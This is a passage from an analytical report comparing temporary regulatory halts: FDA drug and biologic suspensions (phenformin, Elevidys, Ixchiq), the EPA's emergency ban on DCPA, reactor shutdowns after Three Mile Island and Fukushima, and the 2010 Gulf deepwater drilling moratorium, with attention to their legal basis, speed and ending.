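Corcoran held that a hazard was imminent if serious harm was substantially likely during the ordinary withdrawal process, a standard he borrowed from pesticide cases. It did not have to be a crisis. This makes the power much more useful, because it covers a drug that kills a few people every month as well as one that suddenly kills a hundred. The age of the data did not count against the order, since the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them that spring. Corcoran also accepted the 90 days, because he thought a power to stop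 sales immediately implied a power to stop them in an orderly way.

No secretary had used the power before. Almost 50 years later, Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) still described the FDA's use of suspension as rare. The ban on delegation is probably one reason. FDA scientists have to persuade a cabinet member who is busy running a department and who must then defend the finding in a hearing and perhaps in court. An abrupt suspension may also leave patients without treatment. But the main reason is probably that the FDA seldom needs the power. WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025) reported that companies almost always comply with an informal request.

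### Elevidys, July 2025

Sarepta Therapeutics was an exception for three days. It makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that affects boys. The one-time treatment uses a modified virus to carry a gene into patients' cells. Two teenage boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after treatment. In June 2025 Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who couldn't walk but continued for those who could. On 20 June the FDA notified the company that the label needed new safety information.

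On the same day, Sarepta reported that a 51-year-old man in a trial of a different gene therapy had a life-threatening liver injury. He died, and the company told the FDA on 3 July. The public did not learn of the death until 17 July, the day after Sarepta announced a stronger warning for Elevidys and a plan to lay off hundreds of employees.

The FDA asked Sarepta on Friday 18 July to stop all US shipments of Elevidys. It had learned of the death fifteen days earlier, and the public had learned of it the day before. Sarepta (2025) said that the request was informal and arrived shortly after 2:30 that afternoon, when the company had already heard about it from the media. Sarepta refused, arguing that the dead man had not taken Elevidys and that it saw no new danger for patients who could walk. The FDA pointed out that both treatments used the same type of virus. It also used its power to halt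 Sarepta's trials for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, the 51-year-old's disease, but chose only to request a halt for Elevidys, which was already approved.

On the evening of Monday 21 July, Sarepta gave in and agreed to pause all US shipments from the close of business the next day. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, said the pause was necessary to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. Sarepta did not say that it had changed its mind about the safety data. The FDA's request had no legal force, but it was hard to refuse because Sarepta needed the agency's approval for the new Elevidys label and for any future products. The company's shares had also fallen more than 35 percent on the day it refused the request.

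On Thursday 24 July, media reports quoted an anonymous FDA official as saying that reviewers unanimously opposed the return of Elevidys without more evidence, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta's Future Increasingly Uncertain as FDA Eyes New Study for Elevidys*. On Friday the FDA announced that it was investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received the treatment. On Monday 28 July it concluded that the treatment had not caused his death and that Sarepta could resume shipments for patients who could walk. Shipments for these patients had been halted for six days.

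But the boy's death had not prompted the request. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* noted that the announcement did not address any of the three earlier deaths. An informal request does not need to set conditions for ending it, so the FDA could drop this one without explaining what had changed.

Patients who could not walk never regained access. On 14 November 2025, the FDA's *Supplement Approval* (2025) approved a label that no longer included them and that carried a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about fatal liver failure. It also required Sarepta to study liver injury in at least 200 treated patients and report by April 2030. This came 147 days after the FDA's notice of 20 June. Like an airworthiness directive, the label change applies only to the product it names.

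### The faster power that the FDA did not use

The FDA's own regulations let its commissioner suspend the licence of a biologic such as Elevidys, without involving the health secretary, on reasonable grounds to believe that a ground for revoking the licence exists and that this creates a danger to health. Several commentators nevertheless thought in July that the FDA had little choice but to ask. BioPharma Dive noted that the agency had needed two and a half years to force a drug for preterm birth off the market, and 232 days in a more recent case under a reformed procedure, but both were permanent withdrawals rather than suspensions.

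The FDA used this power five weeks later against Ixchiq, a vaccine for the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya. On 6 August it had approved new safety warnings for the vaccine. The FDA told the manufacturer, Valneva, that on 15 August it had learned of four more serious adverse events. It suspended the licence on 22 August, one day after Valneva failed to indicate that it would voluntarily stop distribution.

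After such a suspension, the regulations require the FDA to begin revoking the licence, unless the manufacturer agrees to wait while the problem is resolved. In January 2026 Valneva asked the FDA to revoke Ixchiq's licence, and the agency did so on the 29th, according to the FDA's *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation* (2026).

Legal authority therefore doesn't explain why the FDA only asked Sarepta to stop. The FDA's evidence was probably the bigger obstacle. All three deaths were among patients who could not walk, while Sarepta was shipping only to those who could. To suspend the licence for everyone, the FDA would have had to argue from the shared virus that younger and lighter patients were also in danger, and Sarepta already had a reply to that argument. Sarepta then changed course, so the FDA no longer needed to attempt a suspension.

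### DCPA, 2024

DCPA, sold as Dacthal, is a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. On 6 August 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced an emergency suspension of every product containing it. EPA (2024) described this as the first such action in almost 40 years. Selling, distributing or using DCPA became illegal the next day, when the notice appeared in the *Federal Register*. The danger was to unborn babies, whose thyroid hormone levels could change if their mothers absorbed DCPA. AIHA (2024) lists low birth weight, impaired brain development and lower IQ among the effects linked to such changes.

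Eleven years earlier, in 2013, the EPA had required the chemical's only manufacturer, AMVAC Chemical Corporation, to submit more than 20 studies, according to the EHS Daily Advisor. The data were due in January 2016, but AMVAC did not submit the study of thyroid effects until August 2022. In May 2023 the EPA published its assessment, which found that some pregnant women could be exposed to 10 to 1,500 times the safe amount, according to Sierra's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide*.

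In a separate action, the EPA suspended DCPA's registration because AMVAC still had not submitted other required studies. That suspension would end when the company supplied enough data, whatever the data showed. Food Safety Magazine's *EPA Immediately Suspends Use of Herbicide Dacthal With Emergency Order* reports that the EPA lifted it in November 2023, which was six months after the agency found that the weedkiller was dangerous.

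In March 2024 the EPA wrote to AMVAC to restate the risks, and in April it warned farm workers publicly. It issued the emergency suspension in August. Within weeks AMVAC agreed to cancel its US registrations voluntarily and said it would cancel its international ones too.

The delay did not come from a lack of power. Counting from the point at which each agency already had strong evidence or a specific new warning, the time to halt varied enormously:

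| Product | Evidence in the agency's hands | Halt | Interval | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | Advisers' recommendation, October 1976 | Order of 25 July 1977, with 90 days to comply | About 9 months | Secretary's suspension |
| DCPA | Risk assessment, May 2023 | 6 August 2024 | About 15 months | Emergency suspension |
| Elevidys | Report of third death, 3 July 2025 | 22 July 2025 | 19 days | Informal request |
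| Ixchiq | Four new reports, 15 August 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 7 days | Licence suspension |

The EPA could have acted at once but took 15 months, whereas the FDA obtained a halt in 19 days by requesting one. Part of the EPA's delay is defensible. Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) explains that the agency must meet a heightened burden to justify an emergency suspension. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk* reported that the agency also considered AMVAC's proposals for safer use before concluding that no practical measure would work. Still, given exposures of up to 1,500 times the safe amount, it is hard to see why the process took more than a year.

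The kind of harm probably mattered more than the legal test. A liver failure after an infusion produces a report with a date and a patient. But nobody can trace a child's slightly lower IQ to DCPA used on a particular field of onions, and the mother may never know that she was exposed. There was also no crash or cluster of deaths to make action on DCPA suddenly more urgent.

AMVAC also held the evidence that the EPA needed, and it could keep selling the product while the thyroid study was overdue. An emergency suspension was of little help because the EPA first had to show a danger. A suspension for missing data requires only a missed deadline, not proof of harm, and AMVAC had missed its deadline in January 2016.

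## Reactor shutdowns after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

A regulator can keep a product out of use by doing nothing if the product still needs a licence, which makes its task easier than the EPA's was with DCPA. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, did this in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany and Japan faced a harder problem because their reactors already had licences. German states ordered the oldest reactors to shut down, and the courts later found one of those orders unlawful. Japan's prime minister asked one company to shut down its plant, and nearly all the country's other reactors then went out of use as their routine inspections came due.

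### The American licensing pause, 1979 to 1980

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators could not see clearly from their instruments what was happening, and they reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held and very little radiation escaped, but about 144,000 people left the area over five days. According to the NRC's history of the accident, the agency and the industry had considered such a severe accident almost incredible.

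The NRC's staff then stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences, which companies need to build and run reactors. The freeze has no clear starting date, but it was already under way when the staff described it to the five commissioners on 21 May, 54 days after the accident. The staff expected it to last about three months.

The commissioners asked their general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, how they could make the freeze official. In *Options for Placing Limitations on Reactor Licensing*, Bickwit (1979) identified an obstacle in the NRC's own rules. Once a licensing board, the panel that hears an application, had ruled in a company's favour, the NRC had to issue the licence within ten days. The NRC did not apply this rule to operating licences, because its staff still had to settle matters that nobody had raised before the board. But the rule plainly covered construction permits,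 so a company that won its case had a right to a permit even during the freeze.

Bickwit compared six ways to deal with this. An internal instruction to the staff would be quick and no court could review it, but it could not cancel a right granted by a published rule. A public policy statement had the same weakness, although the NRC had used one to freeze all licensing in 1976 and nobody had sued. Orders in individual cases would certainly bind, but the commissioners would then be acting as judges, which might limit whom they could consult about lifting the freeze. They could also tell the boards to stop deciding cases, though Bickwit doubted that this was proper and thought it would delay work unrelated to the accident.

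The remaining two options were to suspend the ten-day rule or to write a new rule imposing the freeze. The commission would eventually have to repeal a new rule, and a court might object if it did so without notice and comment. An expiry date would avoid that risk, but the commission did not know how long it needed. Bickwit recommended suspending the ten-day rule and announcing the freeze in a policy statement. His advice dealt with ending the freeze almost as much as with starting it, which is sensible and fairly unusual in an emergency.

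The commissioners did not act on it at once. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded their 30 May request for a policy statement with specific guidance on the seven reactors closest to an operating licence. Bickwit supplied a draft in *Policy Statement on Licensing* but reported no consensus among the commissioners about future licensing. Zboyovsky (1979), in a letter to the NRC objecting to the freeze, dated the moratorium to 5 November. That month the commission suspended the ten-day rule and issued a policy statement, much as Bickwit had advised in May.

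Congress considered a moratorium of its own. In May the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 for a six-month stop to construction permits, according to NZPA's *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*. The committee also wanted to keep new reactors from operating until the federal government had approved an emergency plan for the surrounding area. House Speaker Thomas O'Neill expected the House to agree, but on 29 November it rejected a moratorium on construction permits by 254 votes to 135.

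The NRC's freeze on permits probably made the moratorium more likely to fail in that vote. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* (1979), which supported the proposal, conceded that the moratorium was partly symbolic because the NRC had already stopped issuing permits. The moratorium would have affected at most six to eight plants. This is some evidence that a halt removes the pressure to legislate, but the Carter administration also opposed the moratorium, and eight months had passed since the accident.

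President Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident had also nearly recommended a halt. In *Supplemental Views*, its chairman, Kemeny (1979), regretted that a proposal to stop issuing new construction permits had won six votes to four, with two abstentions, when it needed seven. The commission instead suggested that the NRC judge each plant separately, and Zboyovsky's letter cited this suggestion to argue against the freeze.

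TIME's *Nuclear Freeze* reported that 92 plants were under construction and that the NRC had said the freeze would continue for at least six months and perhaps two years. Carter wanted it to end sooner because the revolution in Iran had made imported oil look unreliable, and he calculated that one reactor could replace 35,000 barrels a day. On 7 December, in *President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*, Carter (1979) endorsed the pause and urged the NRC to finish within six months. He could not order it to do so, because the NRC was an independent agency with authority over licensing.

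The NRC lifted the pause in two stages. On 29 February 1980, 338 days after the accident, it gave the Tennessee Valley Authority a licence to load fuel and run low-power tests (NRC, *Sequoyah Nuclear Plant, Unit 1*, 1980). A reactor that has run only briefly at low power contains much less of the radioactive material that makes a meltdown dangerous, so the NRC could allow testing before it had settled all its new requirements. In June it published its requirements for running new reactors at full power, and in August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna Unit 2 in Virginia. More than 40 other reactors received full-power licences over the next nine years.

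The pause therefore ended when the NRC decided what to require. No court or statute forced it to resume.

In August 1980, about 17 months after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC responded to pressure from Congress with a lasting rule that required every nuclear utility to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles of its plant. The House committee had asked for something similar in the first weeks after the accident. The rule turned out to give state governments a way to obstruct a plant, because the NRC could not make them take part in the planning. New York refused to take part for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the plant's owner eventually agreed never to operate it. When Massachusetts also refused to help plan for the Seabrook plant across its border, the NRC changed the rule in 1988 so that it could approve a plan written by the utility alone.

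One existing reactor, Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, stayed shut for much longer. It was out of service for refuelling when the accident happened and was not damaged, but the NRC did not let it restart until 1985.

### Germany's three-month moratorium, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off cooling at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Germany's parliament had extended the working lives of the country's reactors only the previous autumn. Chancellor Angela Merkel announced on 14 March that she was suspending the extension for three months, and the next day that the seven reactors that started up in or before 1980 would shut for the same period.

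A chancellor cannot suspend a statute by announcement, so the government relied on an existing power in section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This section allows the state ministry that supervises a reactor to order a temporary shutdown if the reactor breaches the act or its licence, or if its condition could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The ministry can order a permanent shutdown only if the reactor has no valid licence.

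Nobody had found anything newly wrong with the seven reactors, but government lawyers argued that a suspicion of danger was enough to justify the shutdown orders. The Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, thought the orders were probably unlawful. It argued that a ministry needed to make a full assessment before concluding that there was a danger, or even a suspicion of one, and that no ministry had made such an assessment for any of the seven. Its argument is more persuasive because the institute grew out of the anti-nuclear movement and had little sympathy for the operators.

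The state of Hesse issued its order to the energy company RWE on 18 March, a week after the earthquake. RWE shut down Biblis A, while Biblis B was already offline for maintenance. On 1 April RWE challenged the moratorium in court, the only operator to do so. In Germany, such a suit normally suspends the order unless the authority has demanded immediate enforcement, which Hesse had not done. RWE could therefore have restarted Biblis A while it waited for judgment, but it left the reactor off.

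The government used the three months to commission two reviews. Its Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were generally robust against earthquakes and floods, though the oldest had weaker protection against aircraft crashes. A separate ethics commission recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within ten years. The Reactor Safety Commission did not find the kind of immediate danger that a supervising ministry needs to act under section 19(3). The case for closing the reactors for good was mostly political and ethical, and a parliament can act on those grounds.

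The lower house of parliament passed the thirteenth amendment to the Atomic Energy Act on 30 June 2011. The amendment is dated 31 July, according to VG Berlin (2013), a judgment about access to the chancellery's papers on its drafting. It took effect on 6 August. It ended the right to generate electricity for the seven reactors and for Krümmel, a younger reactor that technical faults had kept offline since 2009. It also set closing dates for the nine remaining reactors, the last in 2022.

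The time to law, from the earthquake to the date of the German act, was 142 days. This was very fast, partly because Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and the drafters were mostly restoring and tightening that older policy. The bill that became the American drug law of 1938 had a similar advantage.

The moratorium expired in mid-June, about seven weeks before the amendment took effect. RWE kept Biblis A off during the gap, although no order required it to. The company would have gained little by restarting a reactor that parliament was about to close.

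### The rulings on Biblis

Hesse's highest administrative court ruled for RWE on 27 February 2013, almost two years after the order. World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* explains that the state's ministry had been enforcing Merkel's decision. The court found that the ministry should have heard RWE before acting, that the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, and that the ministry had not used its discretion properly.

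German law lets an authority skip the hearing when delay would be dangerous. Hesse could hardly rely on this exception, because it had not identified a danger at Biblis. It also could not show that it had weighed the facts about the two reactors there, because it had largely adopted the federal government's reasoning. The American agencies that paused wind energy in 2025 lost in court for much the same reason. A US judge had likewise objected to a blanket moratorium on deepwater drilling in 2010.

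By the time of the ruling, the amendment had closed Biblis permanently. RWE sought only a declaration that the order had been unlawful, and the court accepted that it still had a legitimate interest in one, according to ZNER's *Editorial* (2013). The European airlines that sued over the DC-10 also won after their ban had ended, but unlike them, RWE had a use for its win, since the declaration could support a claim for damages.

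On 20 December 2013, the Federal Administrative Court rejected Hesse's attempt to appeal. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* describes the orders as made without consultation or independent advice on the plants' safety. In *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*, a commentary on the federal decision, Gärditz calls the moratorium hasty and notes that the government announced it before the legislation was in force.

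RWE then sued Hesse and the federal government for €235 million. Another operator, E.ON, claimed about €380 million for the reactors it had shut, but a court in Hanover rejected the claim in 2016 because E.ON had not challenged the orders in 2011. A company that complies with a doubtful order without challenging it may therefore lose its right to compensation.

The shutdown order was unlawful, but the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the phase-out statute in December 2016. It did require the state to compensate operators for some of their losses. The order led to litigation and may have cost the German government some money, but Biblis never generated electricity again.

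### The request to stop Hamaoka

Japan's government had fewer powers and more reason to worry. The Hamaoka plant stands on the coast about 200 kilometres south-west of Tokyo, in a region where seismologists had long expected a great earthquake. On 6 May 2011, 56 days after the tsunami, Prime Minister Kan asked the plant's owner, Chubu Electric Power, to stop every reactor there until it had built better defences, including a seawall. *Opening Statement by Prime Minister Naoto Kan* cited an official estimate of an 87 percent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the region within 30 years.

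When a reporter asked about the legal basis for stopping Hamaoka, Kan replied that there was none and that he had "simply made a request". If Chubu refused, he would keep trying to persuade it. The Independent reported that legal experts agreed he had no authority to stop a power plant. The minister responsible for nuclear power could order a stop if a reactor failed to meet technical standards, but the government had accepted Chubu's position that Hamaoka could withstand the expected earthquake. To issue an order, the government would first have had to explain why it no longer accepted that position.

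Chubu had two reactors running, Units 4 and 5, and a third out of service for inspection. It had permanently retired the other two. Its board met on Saturday 7 May without reaching a decision and agreed to the request on Monday, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Chubu Electric agrees to shut Hamaoka nuke plant* (2011). The delay was understandable, since Toyota, Honda and Suzuki all had factories in the region and demand for electricity would rise in summer. World Nuclear News' *Chubu agrees to Hamaoka shut down* reported that the company maintained the plant was already safe from tsunamis. Chubu stopped both reactors within a week.

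Shanghai Daily's *Japan reactor shutdown decision delayed* called the government's shutdown request to Chubu "a virtual order". That seems right, because Chubu depended on the government for its licences and electricity prices, and refusing would have looked terrible while engineers were still struggling to cool Fukushima. Sarepta was in a similar position with the FDA in 2025, and it also gave way after three days.

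Kan had at least stated a condition for ending the halt. Nuclear Engineering International (2011) reported that Chubu had already announced a 12-metre seawall and plans to put more emergency generators on higher ground, and that the halt was to last until this work was finished. Chubu eventually built a 22-metre wall, but by then Japan had new safety standards, and Hamaoka also needed approval under them.

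### How routine inspections became a national shutdown

Kan did not ask any other company to stop its reactors. Japan had 54 reactors before the tsunami, and the ones that survived it could lawfully keep running. But Japanese law required operators to stop each reactor for inspection about every 13 months. They normally restarted it a few months later. After Fukushima, operators kept stopping reactors on schedule but could not restart them.

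The first obstacle was local consent. Although no statute let a town or prefecture veto a restart, operators had signed safety agreements with nearby local governments, and by custom they did not restart a reactor over local objections. Governors and mayors had usually gone along with the operators, but now they wanted the national government to assure them that the reactors were safe.

The national government then made this harder. In early July 2011 the mayor of Genkai, a town in south-western Japan, agreed to let two reactors at the local plant restart. Two days later the government announced that reactors would have to undergo "stress tests", computer studies of how large an earthquake or tsunami a plant could withstand before its fuel overheated. The mayor withdrew his consent. The law did not require these tests either, but once the government had called them necessary, no governor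 was likely to approve a restart without them.

After the Fukushima accident, the number of working reactors in Japan fell month by month without a general shutdown order. The last one, Tomari Unit 3 in Hokkaido, stopped for inspection on 5 May 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970.

Two reactors, Ohi Units 3 and 4 on the west coast, restarted in July 2012 after passing the first stage of the stress tests. Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda, who had succeeded Kan, had argued that the region would run short of electricity that summer, and the local governor had agreed to the restart. Both reactors stopped again for their next inspections in September 2013, leaving Japan with no working reactor for almost two years.

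Japan passed lasting nuclear safety legislation during the shutdown. In June 2012 parliament passed an act creating the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened that September. It replaced a regulator that had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power and that few people trusted after the accident. The new authority's safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013. They required stronger protection against earthquakes and tsunamis and, for the first time, legally required measures against a core meltdown. They also applied to existing reactors, so operators could no longer rely on an old licence to run a plant that didn't meet the new standards.

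Kyushu Electric Power applied for approval of its Sendai plant on the day the standards took effect. The authority approved the basic design in September 2014, and the city and the governor consented that autumn. Sendai Unit 1 restarted on 11 August 2015, while Hamaoka was still shut. The Sendai unit had stopped for a routine inspection in May 2011 and stayed shut for four years and three months, more than twice as long as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX.

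### Orders, requests and who could end them

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | New licences and permits | Seven operating reactors | Hamaoka, then almost every reactor |
| Legal footing | The NRC's control of licensing | Section 19(3), which the courts held did not justify the Biblis order | A request, local consent and tests that no law required |
| Time to halt | At most 54 days | 7 days to the Biblis order | 56 days to the Hamaoka request |
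| Return to use | Low power after 11 months, full power after 17 | None | Two reactors in July 2012, first under the new standards in August 2015 |
| Time to law | About 17 months to the emergency planning rule | 142 days | About 15 months to the act, 28 months to the standards |

Japan's temporary halt had the weakest legal basis and lasted the longest. A court can cancel an order, as happened in Hesse, but RWE would have had nothing to challenge if the state had only asked it to shut down. Japanese operators were in roughly that position. They could have sued over a formal ban, but it is hard to sue a governor for withholding consent that the law does not require. Companies were free in principle to ignore the governor, but none did.

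The informality also made the halt hard to end. In 1979 the NRC could resume licensing whenever three of its five commissioners agreed, and the German order had an expiry date. In Japan no single official could lift the halt, because nobody had imposed it. An operator first needed its inspection, then local consent, then a stress test and finally approval under standards that did not exist when the reactor stopped. Some of those added conditions were good, since the new standards were much better than the old, and restarting the whole fleet in 2011 under a regulator that had just failed would have been reckless. But a company could not know in 2011 what it would have to do to reopen, and a formal order would at least have required someone to tell it.

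Germany and Japan both wrote their laws while the reactors were idle, which supports the view that a halt provides time to legislate. Germany's three-month limit set a deadline, although Merkel's government also had political reasons to hurry. In Japan the pressure came partly from the operators, which were losing money and could not restart most of their reactors until the new standards existed. American utilities, by contrast, did not need a statute to get their licences, and the House of Representatives could drop its moratorium in 1979 because the NRC had already stopped issuing permits.

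## The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium

In May 2010 the US Department of the Interior halted deepwater oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico because one well had blown out. A federal judge blocked the order 25 days later because, as with the German order against Biblis, the government had not shown that the other installations were dangerous. Unlike Hesse, Interior had time to try again, and it issued a second order with better reasons. Drilling did not restart between the two orders, so the ruling had little effect on drilling.

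### The first order

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, killed 11 workers. The crew had been finishing a well called Macondo for BP in almost 5,000 feet of water. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the sea floor for almost three months. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades meant to seal the well if the crew lost control of it, had failed.

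On 30 April President Barack Obama gave the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to report on what precautions offshore drilling needed. About a week later Salazar announced a freeze on applications for new offshore wells until he had reported, but rigs that already had permits kept drilling. On 28 May, 38 days after the explosion, he suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. The Minerals Management Service, the Interior agency that then regulated offshore drilling, defined deepwater as more than 500 feet and told the operators of 33 wells to stop.

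The moratorium halted only part of the Gulf's offshore oil and gas work. The Department of Commerce's *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), a report by several federal agencies, noted that the moratorium did not apply to 591 deepwater wells already producing oil or gas or to more than 4,500 wells in shallow water. Of about 80,000 offshore workers in the Gulf, fewer than 10,000 worked on the affected rigs.

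Salazar's power came from the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, under which companies lease tracts of federal seabed. The act lets Interior suspend any operation under a lease or permit if there is "a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. Interior's regulations also allow a suspension when operators need time to install safety equipment. Neither ground requires proof that the company has broken a rule, and because of the word "or", a serious threat need not be immediate. Salazar invoked both grounds in a one-page memorandum.

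### Why the judge blocked it

Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for deepwater rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined it. Martin Feldman, a federal judge in New Orleans, granted them a preliminary injunction on 22 June. To get this temporary order, they had to show that they would probably win the case and that money could not easily repair their losses in the meantime. Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, asked only whether Salazar had shown a "rational connection" between the facts he had found and the halt he had ordered, and did not decide whether the act allowed Interior to stop all deepwater drilling at once.

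Feldman found no evidence about the 33 wells. Salazar's safety report analysed BP's accident but did not assess the danger from any other rig, and most of the other rigs had passed an inspection since the explosion. The report also did not explain why the halt should last six months.

Feldman also questioned the depth limit. The order applied from 500 feet, but the safety report discussed the difficulty of drilling below 1,000 feet. The government pointed out that beyond about 500 feet a rig has to float because it can no longer stand on the sea floor. It also submitted tests of blowout preventers. In one study, the blades on three of six rigs failed to cut the pipe at a set pressure, and in a follow-up they failed on 7.5 percent of 214 samples. Feldman could not see how this evidence supported a 500-foot limit, or how flaws in some equipment showed that all of it was unsafe.

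Feldman then considered Salazar's alternatives. Interior could have suspended individual rigs until they met the new safety requirements, and its regulations allowed it to suspend all or part of a lease. Feldman found no sign that Salazar had considered these options or weighed safety against the act's other aim of developing the seabed quickly. He concluded that the companies would probably prove the moratorium arbitrary.

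The government had also damaged its credibility. The safety report's summary said that seven experts chosen by the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed the report's recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly objected that they had never agreed to a blanket six-month halt. The draft they reviewed had recommended a six-month halt only for exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. Interior's inspector general later found that White House officials had inappropriately changed the report after the review.

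The FAA did ground every DC-10 after one crash, which weakens the point of Feldman's question about aeroplanes. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the lawyer David Guest argued that the government could reasonably ground all 747s after a crash until it knew the cause. But all DC-10s shared a design, and inspectors had already found cracks in others. Feldman was right to ask what the 33 rigs had in common with the Deepwater Horizon. It was less reasonable to expect evidence about each rig while the failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed. By that standard, a regulator could rarely stop an industry before investigators had finished. Feldman himself conceded that a rig's compliance with the rules might mean little if the rules were inadequate.

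### Twenty days without an order

Interior told the operators of the 33 wells that the suspension no longer had legal effect. But Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would soon issue a new one, and he repeated this to a Senate subcommittee the next day. An assistant secretary said the same at a meeting with the industry six days after the ruling. One executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting, according to the appeals court's later opinion in the case, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick, 2013). Drilling had still not resumed by 1 July, according to *The Economic Impact of an Offshore Drilling Ban* (Kreutzer and Ligon, 2010), and permits for shallow water, where there was no moratorium, had also slowed considerably.

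On 8 July the appeals court declined to reinstate the moratorium while it considered the case, because it saw no sign that drilling was about to resume. Even without the moratorium in force, no company wanted to start an expensive deepwater well that Interior might stop within days.

### How Salazar rewrote the order

Salazar withdrew the May order on 12 July and issued another to last until 30 November. He now gave his reasons in a 22-page document, the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). He dropped the 500-foot limit and defined the halt by equipment instead. It covered wells drilled with a blowout preventer on the sea floor, or with one at the surface on a floating rig or platform. These were mostly the same wells as before, but he could now explain why the halt applied to them. A preventer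 on the sea floor is hard to reach and repair, and on a floating rig the waves and currents strain the pipe that runs down to the well.

He also gave the government's case for stopping all deepwater drilling, which rested on three problems. One was the equipment. Only a few companies made blowout preventers, using largely standard parts, and tests had just found faults in the preventers on the relief wells BP was drilling to stop the leak. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of 29 deepwater rigs, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspections.

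Containment was another concern. BP had failed for more than 80 days to stop the leak, even with help from other oil companies, and oil executives had admitted to Congress that the industry was not prepared for a deepwater blowout.

The last problem was the clean-up. In March BP had projected that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day from the sea, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900. The Coast Guard did not have enough skimming vessels for one spill, let alone two.

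The clean-up argument is the best of the three because it holds even if the other rigs didn't resemble the Deepwater Horizon. Even a well-run rig has some chance of a blowout, and nobody could have dealt with a second one that summer. Interior's lawyers had raised the point in June, but Feldman dismissed it in a footnote as a "disturbing admission".

Salazar also listed the alternatives he had rejected, which were to let drilling continue under the new safety notices, release rigs early if they met set criteria, or exempt the types of well that the industry considered safer. He said he did not yet know enough to write the criteria. He tied the end date to events he expected by then, including the sealing of the well, the first results of investigations, new safety rules and the end of the hurricane season.

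Doremus (2010), in *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, thought that the first order had been lawful and that the second should survive either way. No court ruled on whether the second order was lawful. Feldman doubted that the 618 new documents showed any fresh thinking, since Salazar could have consulted nearly all the same information in May, but the companies' suit concerned only the May order. He later held Interior in contempt and awarded the companies about $530,000 in costs and fees, a decision the appeals court reversed in 2013. Southwick agreed that the second moratorium was the same "in scope and substance" as the first, but the injunction had barred Interior only from enforcing the May order, not from issuing another. He wrote that it would have been "a very different case" if Feldman had held that the act did not allow such a moratorium at all. An agency can reissue a badly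 explained order with better reasons, but it needs Congress to give it a power it lacks.

### The rules that replaced the halt

On 30 September Interior announced two rules. The drilling safety rule, an interim final rule, set standards for well design, well integrity testing, drilling fluids and blowout preventers. The workplace safety rule gave every operator a year to set up a programme for managing hazards. Salazar lifted the moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he cited the new rules, the sealing of BP's well on 19 September and the return of clean-up equipment.

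Interior had first imposed some of the new safety requirements through a notice in June, without seeking public comment. Law360's *ENSCO Offshore Company v. Salazar et al* reports an October ruling that the department had overstepped its authority. The ruling had little effect because the interim rule had already put many of the same requirements on a firmer legal basis. Interior replaced the interim rule with a final one in August 2012.

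In April 2016, six years after the explosion, the Interior Department issued a well control rule that tightened the standards for blowout preventers and required operators to monitor riskier wells from shore in real time. The department loosened parts of the rule in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

Congress never passed a comprehensive offshore safety statute in response to the spill. The House approved a bill on 30 July 2010 by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate did not vote on it. In 2012 Congress passed the RESTORE Act, which directs most of the water-pollution fines from the spill to the Gulf states but does not address drilling safety.

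Interior wrote the interim rule while the rigs were idle, as the optimistic theory predicts, and Salazar had chosen the moratorium's end date partly to allow time for this. The failure in Congress fits the pessimistic theory, but the moratorium may not have been the cause, because BP had also capped the well two weeks before the House voted, which ended the pictures of leaking oil.

### The wait for permits

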